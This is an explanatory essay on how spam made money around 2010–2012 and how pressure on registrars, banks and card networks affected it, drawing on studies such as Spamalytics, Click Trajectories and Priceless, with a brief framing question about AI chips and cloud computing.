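# How pressure on banks, hosting companies and mail providers reduced spam, and whether the lesson applies to AI chips and cloud computing

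## How email spam makes money and where it can be interrupted

Email spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually sent to sell something. Around 2010, the product was most often a drug. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate by the security company Symantec that 80% of spam advertised medicines without a prescription. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide.

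Mail companies and software firms try to keep spam out of the inbox by filtering each message. Others have put pressure on businesses that spammers depend on, such as banks and hosting companies, and targeted the servers that control networks of infected computers. This second approach also bears on AI policy, because advanced chips and large cloud computing services come from few suppliers.

### Why anyone can write to anyone

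Email servers pass messages to each other using SMTP, a protocol from 1982. Its designers had in mind a small research network whose users trusted one another, and they included no check on the sender's identity. Portland State University's course page *Email Security* points out that the "From" line is just text that the sender types. The basic protocol therefore lets a stranger write under the name of a company's chief executive.

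Sending spam is also very cheap. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) put the cost of a paper mailing at $250 to $1,000 per thousand recipients. The going price for delivering spam was a little under $80 per million, about 1/3,000 of the price per recipient of the cheapest paper mailing.

Content filtering means deciding whether each email is spam from its text and features. When many users label a message as spam, their reports show the software what to look for, as Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) describes. A blocklist instead lists internet addresses that have recently sent spam, so that a mail server can refuse messages from them before looking at the contents. One blocklist, the Composite Blocking List, held between four and six million addresses at any given time in 2008.

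Spammers adapted to both blocklists and content filters. Blocklists pushed them to send through other people's computers, whose addresses had no bad record. This led to large botnets, which are networks of infected computers that one operator controls remotely. To get past content filters, spammers wrote software that makes every message slightly different, and they also sent more messages. One estimate put the total at over 120 billion a day by 2008. If a better filter halves the share of messages that get through, a spammer can send twice as many, which adds little expense as long as sending costs almost nothing.

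### One purchase, from message to parcel

The message is only the visible part of the spam business. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the path from message to sale by buying from the shops that spam advertised. *Click Trajectories* (2011) divides that path into three stages called advertising, click support and realization. In one of its examples, the advertising stage was an email that a botnet called Grum delivered on October 27, 2010. The subject line was about an official Viagra site, and the body was a clickable picture of pills with prices.

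Click support is everything that has to work between the click and the shop. The link led to a domain name registered nine days earlier through a Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names. A browser finds the machine behind a domain name by looking it up on a name server. In this case the name server was in China, and a web server in Brazil returned the page, a shop called Pharmacy Express.

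In the realization stage, the seller gets the money and ships the goods. The seller has a merchant account at an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the seller's behalf and is liable for them to the card network. The checkout button sent the buyer to a separate payment site, running on a machine in Turkey, which collected the card details and gave an order number. The bank that had issued the card then paid the acquiring bank, Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later, a padded envelope arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

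The sale needed every one of these suppliers, so a defender could intervene at several points. A mail company could filter the message, the registrar could suspend the domain name, an internet provider could disconnect the web server, and the bank could close the merchant account. Any of these would have stopped this sale, but they differ in how soon the seller could be back in business.

### Affiliate programs

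Pharmacy Express was a brand of Mailien, an affiliate program based in Russia, so the person who advertised the shop probably did not own it. An affiliate program runs online shops and pays independent spammers, called affiliates, a commission on the sales they bring, typically 30–50% according to Levchenko and colleagues. The program supplies the shop's web pages and arranges card payments, shipping and customer service. The affiliate finds the customers, sometimes with a botnet rented from a third party.

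This arrangement suits both sides. If a program shuts down, affiliates can take their traffic to another, so they do not lose what they have invested in a botnet. Programs pay only for advertising that produces sales, and they keep some distance from the crime of breaking into computers.

Many spammers share one checkout because they are affiliates of the same program. In *Show Me the Money* (2011), Kanich, Weaver and colleagues placed orders through different affiliates of the same program and found that the order numbers came from a single sequence. A program that cannot take cards therefore loses the sales of all its affiliates at once. If the police arrest one affiliate, the others carry on, though losing a top seller costs the program far more revenue than losing a typical one. In the three programs that McCoy and colleagues studied, the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75–90% of the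 revenue.

Those three programs, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, are unusually well documented because a feud between their owners ended in hacking and leaked databases. The records cover more than $185 million in sales. For RX-Promotion the leak included monthly balance sheets, which show where $7.8 million of revenue went between March and September 2010:

| Item | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
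| Commissions to affiliates | 38.1% |
| Goods and shipping | 17.6% |
| Card processing | 13.2% |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% |
| Overheads (staff, servers, domain names, marketing, fines and so on) | 12.8% |
| Left for the owners | 16.3% |

In leaked chat logs, the operators of GlavMed and SpamIt put their own net share at 10–20%. By these figures, RX-Promotion would have made no profit if all its costs had risen by about a fifth.

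### The Spamalytics experiment

How much an affiliate could earn depended on how many messages it took to make one sale, and until 2008 the only evidence was anecdotal. An IBM security specialist had claimed that a single botnet, Storm, was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day" from spam. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues set out to measure the number of messages per sale using Storm itself.

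Storm had three layers. The operator controlled a few master servers at the top. Infected computers at the bottom, called workers, sent the spam. Other infected computers in the middle, called proxies, passed instructions down and reports back up. The researchers infected eight of their own machines in a closed environment, and these became proxies. When a master server sent down a spam template, the researchers' software replaced its links with links to websites they controlled. The workers then sent the altered messages to the people who would have received the originals.

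One of these websites was a close copy of the pharmacy that Storm was advertising. Visitors could browse and fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button returned an error page, so nobody paid or gave a card number. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. They also diverted two campaigns that spread the Storm infection, and gave visitors a harmless program instead of the real one. They argued that the study was ethical because it created no extra spam, since the workers would otherwise have used other proxies, and because it made the people who clicked safer.

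The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, and the workers had instructions to send 347,590,389 messages. Receiving mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million, or about 24%, and filters then caught most of what remained. In the researchers' test accounts, fewer than one in 10,000 of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail. The copied pharmacy received 10,522 visits, not counting automated ones. Twenty-eight visitors tried to buy something, and their carts totaled $2,731.88.

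That is a tiny sum, but the researchers estimated they had diverted only about 1.5% of Storm's spam. By that estimate, the whole campaign would have brought in about $9,500 on each day it was active. That is far less than millions of dollars a day, but it would still add up to $3.5 million over a year of continuous sending.

The response rate comes from one botnet and a handful of buyers, and the researchers warned against applying it elsewhere. It is probably also too low. Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the study, later said in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage On the Spam Payment Trail* (2011) that real spammers discard their domain names quickly to stay ahead of blocklists. His group kept its names in use much longer, and so lost visitors to blocking.

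### Why small costs matter

The experiment's figures show how little room the sender had:

- 347.6 million messages for 28 sales is about 12.4 million messages per sale.
- $2,731.88 for 28 sales is about $98 per sale. At a 50% commission, the affiliate keeps $49.
- $49 for 12.4 million messages is just under $4 per million.

An affiliate with this response rate makes money only if sending a million messages costs less than $4. At the retail price of $80 per million, the affiliate would have spent nearly $1,000 on delivery for each sale and earned $49 from it. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, in which case their main expense was the labor of a few programmers.

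Each sale takes more than 12 million messages, so every extra dollar per million messages adds more than $12 to the cost of a sale. If an affiliate spends $3 per million messages and makes a profit of a little under $1, a cost increase of 50 cents removes about half of that profit. The same increase would be negligible for a company that pays $250,000 to post a million letters.

Not every spammer was this close to being unprofitable. The leaked records show that the median SpamIt affiliate earned commissions at a rate of only $3,320 a year, but the top five affiliates across the three programs each earned over $1 million within twelve months. A small rise in costs could drive out many small affiliates without putting the large ones, who brought in most of the sales, out of business. To hurt the large affiliates, a defender has to raise their costs further or cut off their revenue.

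### What makes a chokepoint

Levchenko and colleagues proposed a way to compare interventions that works for large and small operators alike. On one side is what the intervention costs the defender. On the other is the harm to the business, which has two parts: the cost of replacing the lost resource, and the revenue that the business forgoes in the meantime. In symbols:

harm = R + (d × v)

Here R is the price of an equivalent resource, d is the number of days needed to obtain it, and v is the revenue lost per day. The researchers could not determine exact values, but they argued that the resources differed enough for rough estimates to be sufficient.

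When a spam seller loses part of its operation, the time needed to replace it often matters more than the price of the replacement. Storm's pharmacy campaign had estimated revenue of $9,500 a day. If an internet provider disconnects the web server of a seller that size, and a new one costs $30 and takes an hour to set up, the seller loses a little over $400. A defender who spent two days persuading the provider to act has probably lost more. If the seller instead loses something that takes ten days to replace, the lost revenue alone is $95,000, though the lost profit is smaller because part of that revenue would have gone on commissions and goods.

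Rao and Reiley also wanted defenders to supplement their technical measures with economic pressure at "key choke points", according to *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, a press article reposted on dotat.at. Counting suppliers to see where a few serve most of the trade can be a misleading way to find such points. In Levchenko and colleagues' data, one Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the domain names that spam advertised, and over 80% of the spam led to websites at 100 internet addresses.

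Yet neither the registrar nor the web hosts would have been hard to replace. About 900 accredited registrars sold names in the main international domains, and spammers who bought in bulk could get many names for less than a dollar each. They could also choose from thousands of hosting companies, or relay a website's traffic through millions of infected computers. Criminals sold access to infected machines in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand. Spammers had used the same few suppliers because they were convenient.

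A chokepoint is a resource that many actors need, that few suppliers provide, and that is slow or costly to replace. Domain names and web hosting don't qualify because they are quick and cheap to replace. Card payment does qualify, because few of the world's thousands of banks would knowingly handle payments for goods advertised by spam. Three banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam in the study, measured by volume, and a seller who lost a merchant account could wait days or weeks for another.

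## Tracing spam to three banks, 2010–2011

To find the banks, Levchenko and colleagues collected as much spam as they could, worked out which business each message advertised, and bought from those businesses. Between August 1 and October 31, 2010, they gathered 969 million web addresses from spam. Outside partners, including commercial anti-spam companies, supplied seven feeds of these addresses. Six of the feeds relied on honeypots, mail domains or accounts set up only to attract spam. The researchers also ran the software of botnets such as Grum and Rustock on their own machines and recorded what it tried to send.

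Fewer than one in ten of the addresses were distinct. They contained 17.8 million domain names, but most of these came from Rustock, whose operators filled its messages with millions of random names to clog blocklists.

The researchers' software opened links in a web browser within half an hour of their arrival and followed any redirects to the final page. It did not need to open every link, because nearly all links to a given domain name led to the same affiliate program. The domains it visited accounted for 98% of the links received.

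A second piece of software grouped pages with very similar code. Brand names such as Viagra, Rolex and Microsoft showed which groups sold medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software. The researchers then matched groups to affiliate programs by hand, using quirks in the page code and what they had read on spammers' forums. They identified 45 programs and store brands, of which 30 sold medicines, 10 sold replicas and 5 sold software. Together these had 69,002 domain names and accounted for 38% of the addresses received.

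### Buying from the shops

The number identifying a shop's bank appears only in the card transaction, so the researchers had to place orders. A card company gave them prepaid Visa cards and access to the transaction records. They used a new card for each order, which tied each record to a single shop.

The orders had to look like those of ordinary customers. The researchers connected from internet addresses near the delivery address, because fraud checks compare the two. They bought no prescription drugs, and the only software they bought was software they already had a license for. No affiliate program received more than $277 from them.

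The researchers attempted 120 purchases, and the buyer's bank approved the charge, a step called authorization, in 76 of them. Of those payments, 56 went through, and 49 of the orders arrived. Almost half of the failed attempts were at ZedCash, an invitation-only program selling herbal products, medicines and replicas. The researchers suspected that their many orders had raised fraud concerns there.

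The 76 authorized purchases led to 13 acquiring banks, by the paper's count, although its table lists a fourteenth, in Canada. With two exceptions, payments to different sites of the same program went to the same bank. When the researchers ordered from sites that GlavMed and RX-Promotion advertised on their own support forums, the payments went to the same banks as payments to the spam-advertised copies of those sites. This undermined some programs' claims that they banned spam and that spammers had stolen their page designs.

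### Registrars, hosts and banks compared

Levchenko and colleagues then asked how much spam would stop leading to a working shop if a given number of registrars, hosting companies or banks cut off the sellers. They weighted each domain name by the amount of spam that advertised it. For this calculation they left out spam from the botnet machines they ran themselves, because it would have exaggerated the share of the programs those botnets promoted.

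The weighting makes a large difference. Over 80 registrars served just one affiliate program each, and only two served more than 20, so a simple count of programs shows little concentration. Measured by volume, a few suppliers stand out in every category:

| Resource | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives | Price and time of a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | NauNet, Russia: almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 in bulk, with little delay |
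| Web server | Evolva Telecom, Romania: just over 10% | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of infected computers | From $30 a month, on demand |
| Acquiring bank | Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan: over 60% | Few banks willing to take such sellers | Setup fees, a wait of days or weeks, and part of the revenue held back |

The researchers also looked for a bottleneck among the suppliers who shipped the goods. They identified 13 and concluded that other suppliers were probably easy to find.

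Opening a merchant account directly with a bank also involves the card network and usually a payment processor, and each of them may want to vet the seller. Some intermediaries offered a faster route through accounts they already controlled, but the researchers found none that would provide a working account in less than five days. In five days, a program with sales of $1 million a month would lose about $165,000 in revenue.

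Processors that accept risky sellers hold back part of the proceeds to cover refunds and fines, which adds to the loss. McCoy and colleagues found in the leaked records of GlavMed and SpamIt that processors commonly held 10% for up to 180 days, and that the operators assumed they might never receive it. For a program selling $1 million a month, 180 days of holdbacks would total about $600,000.

RX-Promotion spent about $1 million on card processing in the seven months its leaked balance sheets cover, but only $114,000 on domain names and $66,000 on servers and hosting.

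### Two attempts to cut off domain names

Given NauNet's share, one cooperative registrar might be able to stop a lot of spam. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) examined two cases in which organizations that sell or manage domain names acted against spammers.

The first concerned domain names ending in .cn. For much of 2007 and 2008, the Chinese registry, which manages all such names, sold them for one yuan, or about 15 cents, and spammers bought them in large numbers. On December 14, 2009, the registry began to require paper documents from buyers, and the lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

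Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once and turned to Russia's .ru. By mid-January 2010 they were registering .ru names as fast as they had previously registered .cn names. They kept using .cn names in their messages for about six weeks, probably from a stock bought at the old price. The total volume of spam did not change.

The second case was more selective. eNom, a large American registrar, had been criticized for ignoring complaints about online pharmacies. In September 2010 it agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks whether such pharmacies are legitimate. Liu and colleagues followed 1,223 eNom pharmacy domains that were advertised in spam between September 20 and October 31. By late January, eNom had suspended 825 of them, or 67%.

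That is a high proportion, but most of the suspensions came on December 22, more than seven weeks after the period in which the researchers saw the spam. An earlier study of the Storm botnet had found that spammers advertised a domain for less than six days on average, so they had probably finished using many of the suspended names. RX-Promotion also appears to have anticipated the risk, because 100 of its names moved from eNom to another registrar within three days in late October. eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the sample, so even a perfect response from eNom would not have affected most of them.

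Liu and colleagues thought the suspensions did spammers some harm, because spammers never recovered most of the names. But they concluded that action by a single registrar or registry is likely to be ineffective as long as others keep selling names. In their view, ICANN, which accredits registrars, would have to impose stricter rules worldwide, such as asking buyers for photo identification.

### How easily spammers could change banks

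It was uncertain whether banks were so much harder to replace. In a comment on *Spam as a Business* (Schneier, 2011), a blog post about the research, a reader named Paul Crowley wrote that the banks in the study were clearly the ones that suited spammers best, but that other banks might be only slightly worse. Nobody would know until someone put pressure on the ones in the study.

Stefan Savage, who also co-authored this study, replied that the number of banks mattered less than the cost of losing a relationship with one.

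The researchers had some evidence on this because they kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programs still used the same bank at the end. Others had switched, but nearly always to a bank already on the list. When one order failed for lack of funds on the card, the seller's system immediately tried two more banks, both also on the list. The only new bank was Bank Standard, which, like Azerigazbank, was in Azerbaijan.

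Levchenko and colleagues took this as a sign that few banks were available. But the three programs that moved to Bank Standard on or around January 25, 2011 (GlavMed, RX-Promotion and Mailien) had accounted for almost 59% of the spam volume in the main study. They were the largest customers of the most heavily used bank, and they were able to leave it for a new one at about the same time. It is not known why they moved or how long they had spent preparing.

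A seller who loses an account without warning can fare much worse. After a complaint from Visa in May 2010, an Icelandic bank closed the accounts RX-Promotion used to take payment for controlled drugs such as oxycodone. RX-Promotion's payment provider took 12 weeks to set up replacements, according to McCoy and colleagues.

### A blacklist for card-issuing banks

Defenders could have asked the acquiring banks to drop these customers, but Levchenko and colleagues expected that to be slow, probably slower than the customers could find new banks. It was also unclear whether the sales were illegal in the banks' countries. Patent and trademark laws differ between countries, and many spammers argued that Western governments were protecting their own companies from cheaper competition.

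The researchers therefore looked at the banks that had issued the buyers' cards. Most of the buyers and their banks were in the West. In Kanich and colleagues' data on EvaPharmacy, a program that spammers advertised heavily, visitors from the United States accounted for 76% of the items added to shopping carts. American card issuers could cut off much of the trade without help from banks in Azerbaijan or Latvia.

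The proposal was a "financial blacklist" that would work as follows:

1. Investigators place test orders with the main affiliate programs, and the card records reveal which acquiring banks they use.
2. The investigators add those banks to a list and send it to card issuers.
3. The issuers refuse payments to the listed banks if the buyer is not physically present and the seller's business category is one that spam sellers use.

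The third step depends on the merchant category code, a number in each transaction that describes the seller's line of business. Most spammers did not disguise it. All the software purchases had the code for computer software stores, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases had the code for drug stores. The researchers thought Visa's heavy fines for false codes might explain this. ZedCash was an exception and used a general code for direct marketing. The conditions in the third step would still let an American pay by card at a hotel in Baku whose bank was on the list.

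The main attraction was speed. A test order identifies the seller's bank as soon as the charge is authorized, while the seller needs at least several days to get a replacement account. Investigators could therefore add the new bank to the list before the seller had earned back the cost of moving there. Registrars trying to suspend domain names could not keep up, because a spammer could buy another name before anyone had reported the last one.

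Keeping the list current would also have been cheap. The most that any program received in the study was $277. Even at that amount for each of the 45 programs, one round would have cost less than $12,500. Savage told *The New York Times* that defenders could identify the banks "for basically zero cost", as Softpedia (2011) reported.

American card issuers had set a precedent by refusing certain payments to online gambling sites. The researchers saw a legal basis for doing the same with regulated medicines, replicas and pirated software. Refusing payments for herbal products was harder to justify because the law barely regulated such products.

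Savage wrote in the comments on Schneier's post that he and his colleagues could not yet say whether issuers had the right incentives to take part. A reader asked why Visa and Mastercard should not act themselves. Savage answered that the networks could not enforce American law abroad, whereas an American issuer operated in the country where the sale was illegal. Another reader pointed out that card companies had cut off WikiLeaks without a court order. Savage's co-author Chris Kanich thought they had a stronger incentive in that case, because dozens of American lawmakers had been denouncing WikiLeaks and the fees at stake were small. By his account, the networks could block a seller but had little reason to do so over spam.

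The blacklist also suits small banks better than large ones. Few American cardholders buy medicines online from honest merchants in Azerbaijan, so refusing such payments to banks there would affect few legitimate sales. But illicit payments can also be concentrated at very large banks. *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* (Simonite 2016) describes 300 purchases of fake luxury goods, 97% of which were handled by those three banks. Refusing whole categories of payments to them would affect many more legitimate sellers.

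### What the 95% figure measures

News of the study spread quickly, and its main result changed in the retelling. According to Benton's *Study Sees Way to Win Spam Fight*, which excerpts *The New York Times*' coverage, three companies handled 95% of the card transactions for the goods the researchers bought. Even Levchenko and colleagues, on their project web page, describe Azerigazbank as the bank behind over 60% of "our purchases".

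The paper calculated both figures as shares of spam volume. Shares of the purchases would mean little, because the researchers did not choose their orders at random but tried to cover as many affiliate programs as possible, as Kanich explained in a comment under Schneier's post.

Other versions of the claim refer to payment processors or to revenue. The real finding of that kind comes from the leaked records, where McCoy and colleagues found that three payment service providers (companies that connect sellers to acquiring banks) handled 84% of the revenue of GlavMed and SpamIt. These sister programs had the same owners, so the figure does not describe the whole trade.

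The 95% figure also covers only some spam. The researchers looked at three classes of goods and left out pornography and gambling, which were also popular. They could not apply the method to spam that sells nothing by card, such as messages promoting a stock. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam. It added that the Norwegian parent of DnB Nord, the Latvian bank among the three, had confirmed that it no longer worked with the customer in question.

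All the test purchases used Visa cards, a reasonable choice because few of the programs accepted Mastercard and even fewer took American Express. But in McCoy and colleagues' records, Visa payments made up only 67% of GlavMed and SpamIt's revenue, while Mastercard made up 23% and American Express 6%. The study does not show which banks handled the non-Visa payments.

The researchers could not buy from all 69,002 domains, so they assumed that all of a program's sites used the bank they had observed for that program. Adding up the programs' shares gives about 62% of the spam for Azerigazbank, 17% for the St. Kitts-Nevis-Anguilla National Bank and 15% for DnB Nord. The St. Kitts figure depends most on the assumption. The paper's table of banks lists only six small ZedCash brands as customers there, which together account for less than 1% of the spam. The rest of the 17% comes from assigning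 most of ZedCash's other brands to the same bank. This is plausible, since most of the herbal and replica purchases went through St. Kitts, but two ZedCash brands used banks in Latvia and Germany.

### Spam volume compared with revenue

Weighting by spam volume has a larger effect than any of these limits. A program's share of spam can be much larger or smaller than its share of sales. *Show Me the Money*, published a few months after the bank study, can be used to check how much this matters.

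Kanich and colleagues estimated each program's sales from its order numbers, which ran in a single sequence. If a researcher places order 1,000 today and order 1,500 tomorrow, about 500 other customers tried to buy something in between. To check that the numbers didn't just rise with time, the researchers placed orders a few seconds apart and almost always received consecutive numbers. RX-Promotion used only odd numbers, and the researchers corrected for this.

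The researchers applied this method to seven pharmacy and three software programs in January and February 2011. The pharmacies received over 82,000 orders a month and the software shops over 37,000. They estimated revenue by multiplying orders by an average price, based on the cheapest version of each popular product. The estimates ranged from $200,000 a month for SoftSales to $2.4 million for EvaPharmacy, and totaled about $9.8 million for the ten programs.

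Eight of these programs had used one of three banks in the autumn of 2010. Combining the two studies gives the following comparison:

| Bank in autumn 2010 | Programs | Share of spam volume | Estimated monthly revenue | Share of the ten programs' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan | GlavMed, Pharmacy Express, RX-Promotion | 58.7% | $1.9 million | 19% |
| DnB Nord, Latvia | EvaPharmacy, Online Pharmacy | 13.9% | $2.7 million | 28% |
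| Latvia Savings, Latvia | EuroSoft, Royal Software, SoftSales | 1.3% | $3.9 million | 40% |

Azerigazbank's customers sent most of the spam but earned only about a fifth of the revenue. The customers of Latvia Savings, which is not one of the three banks in the 95% figure, earned about twice as much but hardly appeared in the spam.

These revenue shares are rough. The order numbers include orders from customers who found a shop through a search engine, and orders that later failed. The researchers were least sure how many software orders went through. ZedCash's order numbers did not suit the method, so the comparison leaves out the St. Kitts bank. Some programs had also changed banks by the time of the measurement.

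The estimates hold up fairly well where they can be checked. For RX-Promotion, leaked payment data from June 2010 imply about $58 per order, close to the researchers' estimate of $57. For GlavMed and SpamIt, McCoy and colleagues later found that the method had modestly overstated the number of completed orders, but that the average order was worth between $115 and $135. The $57 that Kanich and colleagues had assumed for GlavMed was therefore probably too low. Valuing every pharmacy order at $100 instead raises the share of Azerigazbank's customers to about 27%, which is still less than half their share of the spam.

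Card payment still looks concentrated when measured by revenue, since the three banks in the table served programs with 87% of the total. But the order in which a defender should approach the banks changes. Azerigazbank ranks first by a wide margin in spam volume, while programs that had used the two Latvian banks accounted for about two thirds of the estimated revenue.

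## Closing spammers' merchant accounts, 2011–2012

Levchenko and colleagues wanted card-issuing banks to refuse payments to a list of suspect acquiring banks. In 2011, the pressure came instead from Visa, which threatened the acquiring banks of spam-advertised shops with fines after drug and software companies complained that their brands appeared in those shops.

### Who is liable for a card payment

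A Visa or Mastercard payment involves at least five parties: the buyer, the issuing bank that provided the card, the card network, the acquiring bank and the merchant. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) describes how the merchant sends the card details and the price to the acquiring bank, which uses the card network to ask the issuing bank for approval. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside and transfers it to the acquiring bank later, often after about a day.

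The buyer can dispute the charge many months later. In a chargeback, the acquiring bank has to return the money and then tries to recover it from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the bank bears the loss. According to American Banker's *Reducing Risk At Heart Of Visa Acquirer Program*, a bank may stay liable for up to 120 days after it closes the account of a merchant with many chargebacks.

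Banks require holdbacks, like the 10% that GlavMed and SpamIt faced, because of this liability. Suppose a pharmacy takes $1 million in a month and then disappears, and buyers dispute 5% of the charges. The bank owes $50,000 plus fees, which it can pay from the $100,000 it has kept. A merchant accused of a crime may lose the whole holdback, which can exceed $1 million.

High-risk merchants also pay higher fees. They might pay 10% or more of their card revenue, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2%.

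Some merchants deal with the acquiring bank only through a sales organization or a payment service provider. A dishonest intermediary can set up shell companies, open accounts in their names and run other merchants' sales through those accounts, a practice called transaction laundering. The bank is still liable for the payments, even if it does not know who the real seller is.

### Visa's rules and the complaint route

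The card networks' contracts prohibited merchants from selling goods that were illegal in the buyer's country, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2012). This made it largely irrelevant whether the sales were illegal in the banks' own countries, which had been unclear. A bank in Azerbaijan that wanted to keep processing Visa payments had to follow the rule, whatever Azerbaijani law allowed.

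In June 2011, Visa tightened its rules as part of its Global Brand Protection Program. It classed online pharmacies as high risk, along with gambling and some kinds of direct marketing. A bank now needed $100 million in equity capital and a good record in managing risk to sign up new online merchants in these categories. From December, intermediaries dealing in high-risk goods and services also had to register. The new rules listed the unlawful sale of prescription drugs and the sale of counterfeits as examples of illegal transactions, and raised the fines.

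Brand owners, payment companies and the White House's coordinator for intellectual property had meanwhile agreed on a simpler way to make complaints. It worked as follows:

1. The brand owner orders its own product from a suspect shop and pays by card.
2. It sends the evidence to the card network, which identifies the acquiring bank.
3. The network warns the bank and tells it about possible fines.
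4. The bank investigates. It can contest the complaint, but otherwise it must prevent further sales of this kind or pay fines that rise with each violation. In the last resort, the network can stop it from offering merchant accounts.

The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade association, opened a shared portal for such complaints in January 2012.

In June 2012, the manager of a pharmacy affiliate program wrote on a Russian forum that since November 2011 Visa had imposed fines of $25,000 for every domain name selling Viagra, Cialis or other branded drugs. Banks passed the fines on to the merchants, and every sizable program had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the manager. GlavMed's average order was worth about $125, and RX-Promotion's owners kept about 16% of their revenue. At those rates, a program would have to fill more than 1,200 orders to pay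 for one fine.

### Following the accounts through 676 orders

*Priceless* measured what happened to the spammers' merchant accounts. The researchers, several of whom had worked on the earlier bank study, ordered from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 programs selling pirated software. They attempted 676 purchases over two years, including those from the earlier study, and 429 succeeded. The card records identified the bank and the individual merchant account, so the researchers could see when a program stopped using an account and what it used next.

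The payments went to 30 banks, although five of these handled only one or two purchases and were probably failed trials. The earlier study had found that three banks handled the payments for most of the spam. One of them, DnB Nord, closed nearly all of its spammers' merchant accounts in February 2011, and programs used another, Azerigazbank, far less after the study named it. The pharmacies moved to banks in Mauritius, Georgia and Latvia, and later to two large Chinese banks. Sellers could evidently find replacements, but most of the pharmacy purchases still went through 12 banks.

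The researchers also obtained data on roughly 170 complaints, starting in November 2011, against the accounts of more than 25 programs. Krebs on Security reports that the researchers submitted their test purchases to the IACC's database, and that several drug and software companies used the data to complain to Visa.

In the autumn of 2011, for example, a medium-sized pharmacy program called PharmCash had one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia. Complaints in mid-November named both, and within two months PharmCash had stopped using them. It opened a new account at each bank, lost both after another round of complaints, and moved to the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China. The first two accounts lasted unusually long after the complaints; in all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

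This is good evidence that complaints closed accounts. To find out whether programs recovered, the researchers looked at their next purchases from a program after it had stopped using an account. They compared accounts that had received complaints with accounts that had fallen out of use for other reasons:

| Accounts no longer in use | Next purchase went through the same bank | Next purchase went through a different bank | No further purchase succeeded |
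|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | 49 (35%) | 66 (47%) | 26 (18%) |
| Pharmacy, complaint (32) | 3 (9%) | 25 (78%) | 4 (13%) |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 18 (41%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (18%) |
| Software, complaint (16) | 2 (13%) | 8 (50%) | 6 (38%) |
| All, no complaint (185) | 67 (36%) | 84 (45%) | 34 (18%) |
| All, complaint (48) | 5 (10%) | 33 (69%) | 10 (21%) |

The clearest difference was in how often programs changed banks. They moved to another bank after 69% of the accounts that drew a complaint, compared with 45% of those that did not. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

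Moving was expensive because the program probably lost its holdback at the old bank, but it did not always mean a long wait. In 13 of the 33 moves after a complaint, the program switched to an account the researchers had already seen it use. One program, 33Drugs, kept accounts at several banks and could send its orders to any of them. A seller like this could keep taking card payments with almost no interruption, and its main costs were the lost holdback and the fees for spare accounts.

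The overall figures do not show that complaints put programs out of business. The share of cases in which no further purchase succeeded was similar with a complaint (21%) and without one (18%). For pharmacies, that share was lower with a complaint (4 of 32 accounts, or 13%) than without one (26 of 141, or 18%).

Only the software programs show a large difference, with 6 of the 16 accounts that had complaints failing, compared with 8 of the 44 that had none. These numbers are too small to prove much. If complaints had made no difference, at least six of the 14 failures would still fall among the 16 accounts with complaints about one time in nine. That calculation also assumes the accounts were independent, but many software programs had used the same accounts in early 2011, probably through a shared payment provider, so one closure could have affected several programs.

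The study has other limitations. A failed purchase could mean that the program had recognized the researchers as test buyers. When accounts closed near the end of the study, the researchers had little time to observe a recovery. All the orders used Visa, as in the earlier study. The researchers placed few orders between April and August 2011, so they had little data on the immediate effect of Visa's June rules.

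### Why software sellers suffered more

The forum evidence makes the software result much more convincing. In late November 2011, an affiliate program called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and asked them to send their traffic elsewhere while it looked for a new one. A program has little reason to invent such a message, because affiliates it sends away may never return. One forum user wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later wrote that all the affiliate programs selling software had closed.

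That was an exaggeration, because some software orders still succeeded in 2012. After November 2011, the payments were spread over eleven banks that the researchers had not previously seen work with programs that sold software. Three of the four banks that had handled the trade until then no longer appeared in the data.

One of those three, Latvijas Krajbanka, had been caught up in a Baltic banking crisis unrelated to piracy, which makes the effect of the complaints harder to isolate. But another Latvian bank, Latvijas Pasta Banka, had handled far more of the software purchases, and its disappearance coincided with a campaign by a major software company.

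The company complained about every program that sold its products, and complained again each time a program found a new account. Stefan Savage, a co-author of *Priceless*, told Krebs on Security that this "all but shut down the entire OEM ecosystem". "OEM" was the sellers' term for pirated software.

Persistence mattered partly because of banks' incentives. High-risk merchants pay high fees, so a bank may tolerate an occasional complaint. If a complaint is certain to follow within weeks, the bank can expect a fine and an investigation before it has earned much.

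It also mattered that the company pursued all the programs at once. If only one program loses its bank, its affiliates can move to others that still take cards, and much of its business goes with them. The pharmacy complaints were less comprehensive, and the pharmacy trade was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable.

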